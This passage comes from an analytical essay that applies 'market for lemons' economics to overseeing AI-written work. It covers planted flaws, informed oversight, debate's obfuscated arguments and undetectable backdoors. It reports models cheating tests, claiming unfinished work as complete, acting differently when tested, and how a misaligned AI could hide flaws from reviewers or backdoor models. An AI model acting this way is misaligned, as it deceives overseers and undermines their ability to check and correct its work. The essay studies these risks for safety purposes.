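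Chen and colleagues build premise 4 into their model. The AI is either aligned or misaligned, and the overseer knows only the probability, π, that it is misaligned. If the AI can distinguish a test from real work, both types behave well in the test and do what they prefer once deployed, so the overseer learns nothing from the test about the AI's type.

Premise 5 is doubtful for overseers who know little about the work. *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* compares them to a client who hires an expert without being able to judge expertise. Such a client gets bad work and doesn't notice. Such an overseer would value the work as if it were sound and keep delegating, so none of the three predictions would come true, and the planted flaws would do more damage than in a market of wary buyers. A review published with the essay replies that understanding an idea is easier than inventing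 it, so a cautious client can still benefit from an expert's work.

The overseer may also be an organisation whose members have different interests. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who decides how much to delegate to an AI and how carefully to check the results. The worker has to do the checking, while the institution cares about the outcome. Some workers rationally delegate more and check less than the institution would like, and arbitrarily small differences in their ability to check can produce very different behaviour. A company could therefore believe all of the first four premises while its employees accept work without taking them into account.

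### Mapping the derivatives model onto a codebase

Suppose a company asks an AI for a payment system of 100,000 lines, divided into 2,000 functions of 50 lines each. A function is a named block of code that does one job. The parts of the derivatives model then correspond to parts of this project:

| Derivatives model | Payment system |
|---|---|
| Bank that fills the products | AI that writes the code |
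| Buyer with limited computing power | Company's reviewers and their software tools |
| Assets, some from lemon classes | Functions, some with a weakness |
| Public list of the classes in each product | Source code, which shows the functions that each feature uses |
| Product that pays all or nothing | Safeguard, such as a login check, that either holds or fails |
| Safety margin | Backup checks that protect the safeguard from a few weak functions |
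| Random filling by an honest bank | Inadvertent flaws scattered through the code |
| Booby trap | Weak functions that the AI has deliberately combined behind one safeguard |
| Bank names the trapped products and classes | AI names the functions and the input that defeats the safeguard |
| Defaults | Failures in use |

A weakness can be harmless by itself. For instance, one function may skip checking its input because another function should already have checked it. Reviewers who examine each function separately have 2,000 to examine. If an attack needs three particular functions together, there are about 1.3 billion sets of three to consider, which would take 42 years at one second each. Real reviewers could rule out most of those sets because most functions never interact, but the AI doesn't have to search if it chose the combination.

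The AI's knowledge also changes what an overseer can learn from a sample. Suppose 200 of the 2,000 functions contain inadvertent flaws. A reviewer who picks 100 functions at random and recognises every flaw in them will find about ten flawed functions, and can infer that about a tenth of the rest are flawed too. If the code instead contains a single planted flaw, the same reviewer will miss it 95% of the time, and the work will look excellent. An AI that knows which functions the reviewer will pick can make sure the reviewer always misses the flaw, as Volkswagen did with the emissions test.

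Arora and colleagues' result does not guarantee that planted flaws in software are hard to find. It depends on an assumption about random graphs, and software is far from random. Functions in software have purposes, so a reviewer can become suspicious of code that does something its purpose doesn't require.

In other respects the company is worse off than the buyer of derivatives. The bank in the earlier example needed 900 lemons to ruin one product, while a single flaw may be enough to ruin a payment system. The bank also had to work with assets that already existed, but the AI both writes and arranges the functions.

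### The AI does the work, but the developer gets the money

In Akerlof's market, the car's owner knows its quality, decides whether to sell it and receives the price. When an AI does the work, it may know where the flaws are, but its developer decides whether to offer the service and receives the payment. The developer may know no more about a particular flaw than the customer does, so a customer who pays less because of possible planted flaws is penalising a company that might not be able to find them either.

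A developer that uses its own AI to write its own software, as Anthropic does, also oversees the work and pays no one else for it. The prediction that buyers will pay less therefore barely applies, though the developer can still delegate less or ask for simpler work.

A lower price would not directly affect the AI even if the customer and the developer were different companies. Brunnermeier points out that a human trader who breaks a limit risks dismissal or prosecution, while an AI system has no profits, career or legal liability of its own. It responds to its objective, training signals, operating constraints and information.

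*What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, an essay written with Tom Davidson, agrees that AIs will probably receive no wage, but suggests that computing power could play the role of wages in economic models. An AI that wanted more computing power for its own purposes would have something to gain or lose from the overseer's terms. The situation would then be closer to the standard models, but only if the AI's access to computing power depended on the quality of its work.

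Akerlof's model applies more directly when companies run AI agents for hire. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* gives the example of a planning agent that hires another agent to summarise part of a contract. The planning agent gets fluent prose from a cheap model that doesn't reliably track which party owes what to whom. The companies behind better agents have costs to cover, so they can leave the market if buyers pay only for average quality.

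### Good AIs do not withdraw

A reservation price is the lowest price at which an owner will sell. In Akerlof's model, the market collapses because owners of good cars have higher reservation prices than owners of lemons and so leave first.

An aligned AI has no reservation price. If 80 of 100 AI systems are aligned and customers cut what they pay by 90%, all 80 will keep working as long as their developers run them. Average quality stays the same, so customers have no reason to cut their offers again. The argument supports a lemon cost and moral hazard, but not an adverse selection spiral among the AIs. A spiral could start only if developers withdrew their better systems.

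The model that Chen and colleagues use shows what can replace the price. An AI's good action gains the overseer *G*, its bad action costs the overseer 1, and the overseer can only deploy the AI or not. Without a useful test, the overseer should deploy it only if

(1 − π)*G* > π, which means π < *G*/(1 + *G*).

In the example of the $100,000 program and the $1 million flaw, *G* is 0.1, so the company should refuse the program, even for free, if the chance of misalignment is more than about 9%. A small rise in its estimate past that level can take the company from accepting every program to accepting none, without the price gradually falling first.

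Tougher terms could even drive out the bad sellers before the good ones. In the same model, an aligned AI shares the overseer's payoffs and always wants the job. A misaligned AI gains *R* from acting badly in deployment, loses 1 if it behaves well there, and gets nothing if the overseer doesn't deploy it. Suppose the overseer hides whether each task is real or a test. If *R* is small, the misaligned AI would rather lose the job than take a substantial risk of having to do it properly. This is the reverse of Akerlof's result, but it depends on the overseer keeping the AI uncertain about which tasks are real.

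Without a reservation price, good sellers also lose a way to prove their quality. A bank can keep some of its derivatives to show confidence in them, but an aligned AI has no share of the software to keep. It can say that its work is sound, but a misaligned AI can say the same just as easily.

Training can still worsen the selection a buyer faces, even if no good seller leaves the market. *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* notes that non-experts cannot reliably reinforce expert work because they cannot distinguish it from work that only looks expert. If developers train AIs on non-experts' approval, later systems may produce work that is more convincing but no better.

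### Copies of one model share its faults

Someone who buys ten cars from ten owners spreads the risk. If each car has a 2% chance of being a lemon, there is about an 18% chance of getting at least one, but almost no chance that all ten are lemons. Getting ten programs from copies of the same AI doesn't spread the risk, because the copies are either all aligned or all misaligned. If the chance of misalignment is 2%, there is a 2% chance that all ten programs come from a misaligned AI and a 98% chance that none do.

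The average number of bad items is 0.2 in both cases, so a buyer who cares only about averages would pay the same for either. A buyer who could survive one failure but not ten at once should pay less for the copies or divide the work among unrelated systems. Correlated failures also weaken the protection from pooling in the derivatives model, whose safety margin depends on independent defaults largely canceling out.

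Adding more copies as reviewers doesn't solve this. Brunnermeier compares a hundred nearly identical AI reviewers to a single reviewer who votes a hundred times, since they will tend to miss the same errors. Competition among copies may not help either. *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* quotes the economic argument that a principal can hold an auction among agents and choose the one with the smallest incentive problem. An overseer can easily run thousands of copies of an AI, but gains nothing by choosing among them if they share the same unwanted aim.

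Identical copies do help the overseer in one way, because proof that one copy planted a flaw is evidence against every copy of that model, whereas one owner's lemon is little evidence about other owners' cars. A misaligned AI that understood this would have a reason to plant flaws rarely and save them for when they mattered.

### One disaster instead of low average quality

A misaligned AI might want influence more than any gain from a particular job. *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* discusses a scenario by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano in which AI systems gain resources through ordinary delegated work and later use them against human interests. In this scenario, most of the loss occurs outside the delegated task. Economic models of delegation measure how much an agent can extract from its task, but they do not predict what it will do with the proceeds.

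An AI with such an aim has good reason to do nearly all its work well, because good work earns it more access. Its work could be better on average than that of a careless but harmless system. The overseer's records would then make the more dangerous system look better.

If the possible loss is large enough, no discount on the AI's fee can make the work worth accepting, either. Suppose the planted flaw in the $100,000 program would cost $1 billion instead of $1 million. Even if the chance of misalignment is only one in 10,000, the expected loss is $100,000, which equals the program's whole value. The company then has to delegate less or ask for different work. But if most of the $1 billion loss would fall on other people, the company might ignore that part and accept the program.

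The possibility of a single disaster also affects a disagreement about how hard it is to check AI work. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* attributes to Christiano the view that verifying solutions is generally easy in some sense. A commenter on the post replies that one hard-to-verify property is enough to block delegation if people's survival depends on it. Both claims can be true of the same piece of work. A company can easily check that a payment system is fast and adds up correctly, but may have no feasible way to check that it contains no backdoor.

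A misaligned AI can still be worth using for limited jobs. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* gives the example of Alice, who is better off when Bob decides for her even though his values differ from hers, so she would pay him a fee smaller than her gain. The paper concludes that delegation can make sense in particular contexts despite misalignment, but that delegating everything requires almost perfect alignment.

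In the medical setting that Fudenberg and Liang study, the designer can limit the damage by restricting how many patients the AI can affect. If 25% of patients need a treatment and the designer gives the AI only an attribute that separates 1% of patients from the rest, the AI can cause at most 1% to be mistreated. This works because treating one patient wrongly doesn't harm the others. In software, a flaw in one part can often harm the rest. For example, a flaw in 50 lines can expose the data that the other 99,950 lines handle. An overseer who delegates only a small part of a program may therefore still risk losing the whole system.

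### When the overseer lacks the concepts

So far we have assumed that the overseer would recognise a flaw if someone pointed it out. Brunnermeier questions this assumption in his paper for the Jackson Hole central banking symposium in August 2026. He describes an adverse scenario that he calls speculative, and he thinks the benefits of AI in finance probably outweigh its risks.

With ordinary asymmetric information, one side knows facts that the other does not, but both describe the world in the same terms. Two traders may disagree about whether a central bank will raise interest rates, but both understand what a rate rise is. Under what Brunnermeier calls asymmetric understanding, one side can reliably predict how the other will respond, while the other side's best account of the first is systematically wrong. An AI trained on much of what people have written may be able to predict people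 well, even though they cannot express the rule behind its decisions in their own concepts.

His example is a 2016 Go match between the champion Lee Sedol and AlphaGo, a program built by the AI company DeepMind. Professional commentators thought AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game was a mistake, although they could see the whole board and knew all the rules. The move helped AlphaGo win. The asymmetry disappeared for that move once the commentators worked out its purpose.

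A lack of relevant concepts differs from computational asymmetry in what would help the buyer. If an AI identifies the one input that makes a routine malfunction, a programmer can run the routine and see the fault. But an overseer who lacks those concepts could examine a flawed step in an unfamiliar design without seeing what is wrong with it, and more computing power might not help. Someone can also understand a problem fully but be unable to do the search, as with factoring a large number. An overseer of AI work could face either difficulty or both.

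Asymmetric understanding would strengthen premise 2, because an AI that can predict its reviewers could put flaws where they are unlikely to look. It would also complicate premise 4. Chen and colleagues assume that an AI has a fixed type that suitable tests can reveal. Brunnermeier argues that an AI has no such type and that its explanations of its decisions come from the same opaque process as the decisions. He also notes that an AI's behaviour can change with its instructions, retraining and the oversight it expects.

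Brunnermeier claims that asymmetric understanding makes markets "break down sooner". Unequal information can discourage people from trading, as in Akerlof's model, but prices normally reduce this problem by revealing some of what better-informed traders know. Other traders can learn from a price only if they understand how information affects it. Brunnermeier argues that when AI systems with unreadable decision rules do much of the trading, people can no longer infer that information from prices, so they leave the market earlier.

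Brunnermeier offers no formal model or data for this claim, and it applies mainly to markets where many people trade at public prices. A company that commissions one payment system has no such price to learn from. It relies on the AI's explanations, reviewers' reports and the record of earlier work. If it cannot interpret those, it has less evidence to set against its fear of lemons, so a similar effect is plausible, though Brunnermeier doesn't extend his claim to this case.

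People can sometimes manage without a deeper explanation. Brunnermeier notes that doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before scientists explained how it worked, and that the explanation did not change how they prescribed it. Trials were enough because aspirin's effects are stable and a drug cannot adapt to the trial. A misaligned AI might adapt to how it is tested, so a record of good results would be weaker evidence about its work than trials were about aspirin.

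A computer-checked formal proof could help more, even if no person can follow it. Brunnermeier cites the mathematician Terence Tao's concern that AI is producing verified proofs faster than mathematicians can absorb them. That may not matter to an overseer who only needs to know that a program never pays the same invoice twice. The overseer has to understand the statement being proved and trust the checker, but doesn't have to understand the proof.

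## Whether the AI knows where the flaws in its work are

An AI certainly knows about a flaw that it put in on purpose. It might also notice a flaw and say nothing, overlook one that it would find if someone asked it to look, or make a mistake that it could not find at all. All of these could happen in the payment system of 2,000 functions:

| Example | Does the AI know? | Does it have a seller's advantage? |
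|---|---|---|
| The AI combines three weak functions so that one particular input gets past the login check | Yes | Yes |
| The AI sees that an earlier function never checks its input, and carries on without mentioning it | Yes | Yes |
| The AI overlooks the missing check, but would spot it in a review | Not yet | Not until it looks |
| The AI misunderstands a banking rule, and would misunderstand it again in any review | No | No |

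The rigged login check and the unmentioned missing check are planted flaws, because the AI knowingly left them in the work. The overlooked check and the misunderstood rule are inadvertent.

### Inadvertent flaws and noisy quality

If neither the buyer nor the seller can tell at the time of sale which items are bad, quality is noisy but there is no lemons problem.

A discount doesn't prove that the AI knows whether its work is flawed, because random variation in quality can lower the price as much as fear of lemons does. Suppose no AI is misaligned, but 2% of programs contain an accidental flaw that costs the company $1 million. If a sound program is worth $100,000, the company will pay at most $78,000, the same as if it feared a 2% chance of an equally costly planted flaw.

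Whether the AI knows about the flaws matters when the company asks about them. If the AI knew which programs were flawed and truthfully said so, the company could reject those, and the average value would rise to 0.98 × $100,000 = $98,000, a gain of $20,000 a program. An AI that doesn't know about the flaws can truthfully say that it knows of none, but that answer is worth nothing to the company. The company has to pay for a search instead, and the AI doesn't already know where to look.

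Nobody can place accidental flaws strategically, either. If the flaws are independent, a company that buys 1,000 programs can expect about 20 bad ones, give or take four or five, and can budget for them.

### The informed oversight problem

Flaws that only the AI knows about cause problems in training as well as in buying the AI's work. Developers train an AI partly by rewarding work that an overseer judges good. If the AI can cheat in a way the overseer doesn't recognise, the training rewards cheating. Christiano named this the informed oversight problem. To reward the right behaviour, the overseer needs to know whatever the AI knows about its own work.

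For example, an AI asked for an original story can, with very little effort, plagiarize one from an obscure book and change the names. An overseer who wants to rule out plagiarism has to compare the story with everything ever published, although the AI could reveal the plagiarism by naming the book.

One of Christiano's examples is an AI that defends a computer system against attackers. He argues that showing the overseer everything the AI observes may not be enough, because the AI may understand parts of it that the overseer does not. For instance, the overseer could read the same network log as the AI and fail to recognise an attack.

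### Flaws that models recognise and leave unreported

In experiments, models have sometimes deliberately concealed misconduct. There is more evidence of models doing something they can recognise as wrong and not volunteering it.

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes tests of o3, an OpenAI model that often cheated on programming tasks. METR asked o3 whether a cheating plan it had just written matched the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten. On some other tasks, o3 reliably said that its cheating was what the user wanted, so it didn't always recognise the problem.

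The cheating METR saw was also easy to spot. The models usually described it openly in their output, and the resulting programs tended to fail in obvious ways. METR warned that if developers punished the cheating they detected, models might learn subtler forms of it.

In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 often skipped the harder parts of large, loosely specified tasks and then announced that it had finished. When he asked whether it had completed the full instructions, it typically answered at once that it had not. Opus 4.6 did better but had the same problem. His account is based on his own experience with unusually difficult tasks, so it doesn't show how common the behaviour is.

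*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites developers' published figures for impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed the task in 29% of samples. Impossible tasks are an extreme case, since an honest model can only report failure.

A later admission does not prove that the model was aware of the flaw while it worked, because the question may have made it look for the first time. Greenblatt is unsure whether Opus had the knowledge readily available, and he doubts that the behaviour is intentional sabotage. He suspects that training on hard-to-check tasks rewarded work that looked finished. In either case, the overseer's immediate remedy is to ask the AI about flaws. This works as long as the AI answers truthfully, but a misaligned AI with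 a reason to hide the flaw might not.

### Training models to confess

Developers can also train a model to volunteer what it knows. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), OpenAI researchers trained models to write a separate confession after each main answer. They rewarded the confession's honesty separately from task performance, so that a model would not lose its task reward by admitting that it had cheated. The confessions had a low false-negative rate, meaning the models seldom failed to admit misconduct.

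Researchers taught models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions. The training carried over to a very different setting, in which the models admitted to hidden misaligned objectives. This is encouraging because a developer who doesn't know about a planted flaw can't train a model to confess to it, and has to hope that honesty learned elsewhere will carry over.

Both methods change the network that does the ordinary work, so they could in theory affect its performance. *Split Personality Training* avoids this by training an honest persona in an add-on that stays off while the main model works, so the training cannot alter the main model's behaviour. The persona reviews the output afterwards.

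Confession could remove much of the seller's advantage if it worked on a misaligned AI. But researchers can measure its false-negative rate only on misconduct they have identified in some other way. A low rate on those cases doesn't show how the model would behave when it had good reason to believe that nobody could find the flaw. Even a perfectly honest confession covers only what the model knows or can discover.

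### Flaws that models could find if asked

A model can have the knowledge needed to correct an error and still leave it uncorrected. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested this by showing models the same error in two ways. In one version a user made the error, for example by saying that 1 + 1 is 3. In the other, Tsui inserted the same wrong statement into the model's own answer and let the model continue. He measured the difference as a blind spot:

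blind spot = 1 − (share corrected when the error is the model's own) / (share corrected when it is the user's)

The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models. With a blind spot of that size, a model that reaches the right answer after 80% of a user's errors would do so after only about 28% of the same errors in its own text. These models do not write out long reasoning before they answer. Tsui found that their training data contained almost no examples of a writer stopping to correct a mistake, whereas data produced by reasoning models contained many. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%.

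Tsui planted those errors himself and chose ones that models could often correct. He also collected errors that models had made naturally and showed them back to the models as if someone else had made them. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of these. A better prompt might have exposed some of the rest, but the models probably lacked the ability to recognise many of them.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* finds a similar asymmetry in stated confidence.

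The 2026 study compared how confident models were in an answer when it was their own and when a user had proposed it. For one cluster of wrong answers, the models' confidence was close to zero when a user had proposed the answer, but up to 60% when it was their own.

Tests on programming tasks are less artificial. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 tasks that required changes of 107 lines on average. A second copy of the same model then read each finished patch (set of code changes) and estimated the chance that it worked. In a variant, the copy had to look for bugs before estimating.

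| Model | Patches that worked | Average estimate, ordinary review | Ranking score, ordinary review | Ranking score, bug hunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The ranking score is the chance that the reviewer gives a randomly chosen working patch a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failing one. Guessing scores 0.5, so in an ordinary review the models could barely tell their working patches from their failing ones.

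The bug hunt sometimes uncovered a flaw that the ordinary review had missed. For example, one patch that failed was supposed to make a library website return an extra identifier. The ordinary reviewer thought the change looked right and gave it an 85% chance of working. The bug hunter noticed that a different function would still leave the identifier out of the results, and gave the patch a 25% chance.

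Hunting for bugs, though, lowered GPT's estimates almost equally for working and failing patches, by 11 and 12 percentage points, so it didn't help GPT tell them apart. Claude's estimates fell by 8 points for working patches and 16 for failing ones, which suggests that the search did help Claude, but with only 100 tasks the difference could be due to chance.

These reviewers could read the code but not change it, and they had not written it. The copy that wrote a patch might remember taking a shortcut that its reviewer cannot see. The results are therefore weak evidence about planted flaws, but they suggest that many of the failures were inadvertent, since a copy with the same abilities often could not recognise them even when it searched.

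### Forecasting failure without locating a flaw

Newer models can solve much harder problems, but their confidence can still be far too high. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometry that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. They removed conjectures that someone had already settled or that had faulty statements, which left 87. The model's average forecast for these was 61.7%, which implies about 54 successes, but it settled nine.

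The design probably exaggerated the model's overconfidence, because the model chose the problems itself and would tend to choose those whose difficulty it had underestimated. Its forecasts were still informative, in that a conjecture it settled had a higher forecast than one it didn't in about 71% of such pairs. It settled four of the 17 conjectures to which it had given at least 75%, and five of the other 70.

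The model made these forecasts before it attempted the problems, so they measure whether it could recognise a hard task. An AI seller needs to know whether a particular piece of work is bad. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) separates these two abilities in an AI agent that was rewarded for stating confidence that matched the eventual outcome. The agent got better at identifying tasks it would fail, but not at telling which of several attempts at the same task would fail. The clearest results came from fairly small models in text-based games, so larger systems may differ.

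Other studies also found that models tend to be overconfident, though not uniformly. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found the greatest overconfidence on hard tasks and some underconfidence on the easiest ones. Kaddour and colleagues saw confidence fall during most of GPT's and Claude's attempts, but by about the same amount whether the attempt was going to succeed or fail. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that several models became more overconfident as they worked through tasks with many steps. It also found that successive Claude models were getting better at estimating their chances in advance, so this kind of ignorance may shrink.

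An honest AI that knew better where its flaws were could point its overseer to the doubtful work. A misaligned AI could use the same knowledge to find some of its accidental flaws and keep quiet about them, which would in effect turn them into planted ones. Reviewing its work would then give it an advantage over the overseer that it didn't have before.

### Obfuscated arguments

An AI can also know that its work is wrong without knowing where. Barnes and Christiano found this in *Debate update* (2020) while testing debate, a method in which two AIs argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. In their experiments, people played the AIs. Barnes and Christiano hoped that the honest debater could point the judge to the mistake in a dishonest argument, however long it was.

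They found that a dishonest debater could often build what they call an obfuscated argument, a long argument with a fatal error that neither debater can locate. They illustrate the idea with RSA-2048, a very large number that is known to have prime factors even though nobody has published them. The dishonest debater claims that it has none, picks a number *X*, and argues as follows:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor smaller than *X*.
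2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor larger than *X*.
3. Therefore it has no prime factors.

At least one of the first two steps must be false, but the honest debater would have to find a factor to say which, and the dishonest debater doesn't know which either. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would fool a judge, who could learn that proving a number has factors is much easier than finding them. They found harder cases in physics, where they could construct such arguments for every question they studied.

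In general, the debater chooses a supporting claim that would probably be true if its answer were right, and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. It asserts the claim and repeats the process. If the answer is wrong and the claims are independent, the chance that ten of them are all true is about one in a thousand. So the argument almost certainly contains at least one false claim, but the debater doesn't know which.

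A judge who checks only a sample of the steps learns little about whether the argument is sound. If one step in 1,000 is wrong and the judge can check 20, there is a 98% chance that all 20 will be correct, as they would be in a sound argument. The honest debater can only say that there must be an error somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, notes that this strategy takes the dishonest debater little computation. Researchers have since designed debate methods to counter it.

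This result shows that the lemons argument does not require so strong a premise. Someone selling a used car has an advantage over the buyer if they know the car is bad, even without knowing which part is about to fail. An AI that knowingly argues for a false conclusion has the same advantage over its overseer. But even a full confession would be of limited use, because the AI could say only that the conclusion is wrong, not where the argument fails.

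### Undetected errors without intent to deceive

Bowkis and colleagues at AISI argue that dangerous errors can stay hidden even if the AI is not trying to hide them. They consider a plan in which AIs do the research needed to make later AIs safe, and assume that none of these AIs has a secret aim. Much of this research consists of what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear standard of success and which people systematically misjudge. One example is deciding how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a much more capable one.

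The problem arises when developers train the AI on people's approval. Suppose its drafts contain 100 errors, of which reviewers would spot 90. Training teaches the AI to avoid those 90 but gives it no reason to avoid the other 10. Reviewers then find nothing wrong, and if they still believe they catch nine errors in ten, they will conclude the work is almost perfect.

These errors are therefore only partly a case of noisy quality. Neither side knows where they are, so the AI has no advantage to exploit. But training has left them where reviewers don't look, much as a misaligned AI would have done on purpose, whereas the accidental flaws in the 1,000 programs were scattered at random.

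AIs may also make mistakes that people would not think to check for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI that writes a test for secret scheming and saves it in a file called "scheming_test.py". The model being tested can learn the test's purpose from the file name, and a human researcher would be unlikely to make that mistake. The model could also learn the purpose from less obvious clues in places that no reviewer inspects.

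Errors can also be correlated among copies of one model and among different AIs trained on the same data. Suppose ten research papers each conclude that a new model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the errors were independent, the chance that all ten are wrong would be about one in ten million. If all ten rely on the same assumption, which has a 20% chance of being false, the chance that they are all wrong could be 20%. Even if the uncertainty stated in each paper is correct, it would be a mistake to treat the papers as independent evidence.

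In most fields, later experiments or failures in use eventually expose such errors. Bowkis and colleagues point out that this may happen too late for a safety assessment, since a mistaken one could lead a company to release a dangerous system. Their paper presents an argument and does not measure how often these errors occur. They acknowledge that many errors in current AI research are fairly easy to catch, but they expect that to change as AIs take on work that is harder to verify. Making the AI honest would not solve the problem, because the AI would sincerely believe that its work was sound.

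## How hard it is for an overseer to find the flaws

An overseer who cannot rely on the AI to report the flaws in its work has to search for them. Premise 2 of the lemons argument is that this search isn't feasible. Whether that is true depends on how common the flaws are, how widely each one is spread through the work, and how reliably a reviewer recognises a flaw when reading it.

### Spot checks

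Suppose a piece of work has 200 parts, two of which are flawed. A reviewer reads 20 parts chosen at random and recognises any flaw in them. The chance that both flawed parts are among the 180 unread ones is

(180/200) × (179/199) ≈ 0.81

so the reviewer finds at least one flaw about 19% of the time. To have a 95% chance, the reviewer would have to read 155 parts. If 20 of the 200 parts were flawed, reading 20 would find at least one about 89% of the time.

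Some flaws show only when a reviewer reads several parts together, as with the three weak functions in the payment system. The table compares two separate flaws with one flaw spread over three parts.

| Parts read, out of 200 | Chance of finding at least one of two flawed parts | Chance of reading all three parts of a spread-out flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19% | 0.09% |
| 100 | 75% | 12% |
| 155 | 95% | 46% |
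| 197 | over 99.9% | 96% |

To find a flaw that depends on three parts of the work, a reviewer has to consider those three parts together, not just read each one, and work with 200 parts has 1,313,400 possible sets of three.

These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every flaw in the parts they read. A reviewer who recognises only half the flaws would miss both flawed parts a quarter of the time, even after reading all 200.

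### Proving a flaw and proving there are none

In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the AI safety researcher Jan Leike says that people are not very good at finding all the bugs in code, but can much more easily judge whether a reported bug is real. Complexity theory has a precise version of this difference.

NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. If a program runs quickly and the overseer has defined misbehaviour exactly, then whether the program misbehaves on some 1,000-bit input is one such question, and the proof is an input on which it misbehaves.

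coNP is the class of questions for which every "no" has a short proof. Whether the program behaves correctly on every input of 1,000 bits is a question of this kind, because one bad input settles it. But there is no known short proof of a "yes" that works for all correct programs, and trying every input would take about 10<sup>301</sup> runs. Most complexity theorists believe that NP and coNP are different classes. If so, then whatever system of proof an overseer adopts, some correct programs will have no short proof of correctness in it. Nobody has proved this. If P equalled NP, there would even be a fast general method for finding the bad inputs.

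An honest seller of derivatives has the same difficulty in proving that there is no booby trap.

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth gives a more extreme example in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. Writing a program that halts is trivial, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts.

Both results are about methods that must work for every program. An overseer has to judge only the program in front of them, and can refuse it if they can't tell whether it is sound. Paul Christiano made this point in reply to Wentworth with the example of a client who asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. A pile of 6.0000001 inches would be very hard to judge, but the client can ask for a taller one. Likewise, a client who wants a program that halts can send back any program that doesn't obviously halt.

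Wentworth answered that a hostile supplier would look for work that seems obviously fine but isn't. Worst-case hardness can't settle this disagreement, because it shows only that some hard cases exist, not how often they occur in ordinary work or how easily an AI could create one that looks ordinary. Arora and colleagues could rely on a separate assumption about average cases, but there seems to be no equally well-tested equivalent for ordinary software.

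### Undetectable tampering with trained models

For one kind of product, a machine learning model, there is a proof that flaws can be hard to find in more than the worst case. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that hires a company to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The bank can easily measure the model's accuracy on a sample of past applications, but it learns little from that sample about how the model handles rare inputs.

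They proved that a dishonest trainer can keep a secret key to such a model. With the key, the trainer can take any application, change it very slightly and get whichever decision they want. This hidden control is called a backdoor. How well it stays hidden depends on what the bank can examine:

- **The bank can only run the model.** The trainer can tamper with any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories). Without the key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the tampered model and the original differ. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist.
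- **The bank can inspect everything, including the model's internal numbers and its training data.** Here the proof covers only two simple families of model. For one family it assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points, are hard. For the other it assumes that planted clique is hard, the same problem that supplies much of the evidence for the derivatives model.

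In both cases the tampered model is computationally indistinguishable from an honest one, so the bank is a bounded buyer, as in the derivatives model. But the theorem is about trained models, so it doesn't show that an AI can hide a flaw equally well in a payment system or a research paper. It applies most directly to an AI that trains other AIs, because the work that AI hands over is a model.

Later research has found limits to the second result. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that both families have only one hidden layer, whereas modern networks have many. In the lattice-based family, someone without the key can efficiently find manipulations even stronger than those the key provides. Tampering in that family is still undetectable, but it gives the trainer no special power.

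Bogdanov and colleagues then proved that a trainer can tamper with certain deep networks so that they are statistically very close to honestly trained ones, and even a buyer with unlimited computing power could barely tell them apart. The proof covers networks with a fixed random first layer and later layers that don't stretch or shrink differences between inputs too much. The trainer's secret makes it possible to find pairs of different inputs that the network treats as nearly identical, which could help someone slip a harmful input past a filter.

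Honestly trained networks of this class contain such pairs too, but under standard cryptographic assumptions nobody can feasibly find them. The tampered network is therefore hardly any worse than an honestly trained one, and the trainer's advantage comes almost entirely from knowing where the weakness is.

Researchers have also extended the 2022 work to language models. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, the extension uses a cryptographic tool that is far too slow for practical use, and even its honest models must contain specially scrambled circuits.

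Some ways of tampering cannot have this protection. For example, Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that if an attacker influences a model only through the labels on its training examples, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can recover the hidden trigger. If training on those examples teaches the trigger to a model, the defender can run the same training and learn it too. In experiments on four language models, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked for the attacker and was impossible to recover.

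The defender needs examples of the trigger, which a careful attacker could make scarce. The result also wouldn't restrain an AI that ran the whole training process, because the AI could tamper in other ways.

An overseer can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see. Their example is a program that adds numbers on a fixed cycle, like hours on a clock, and gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To add *x* and *y*, the user picks a random number *u* and has the program compute *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, then add the two results. The *u* cancels out. The three answers are all correct more than half the time, so repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common result almost always gives the correct sum.

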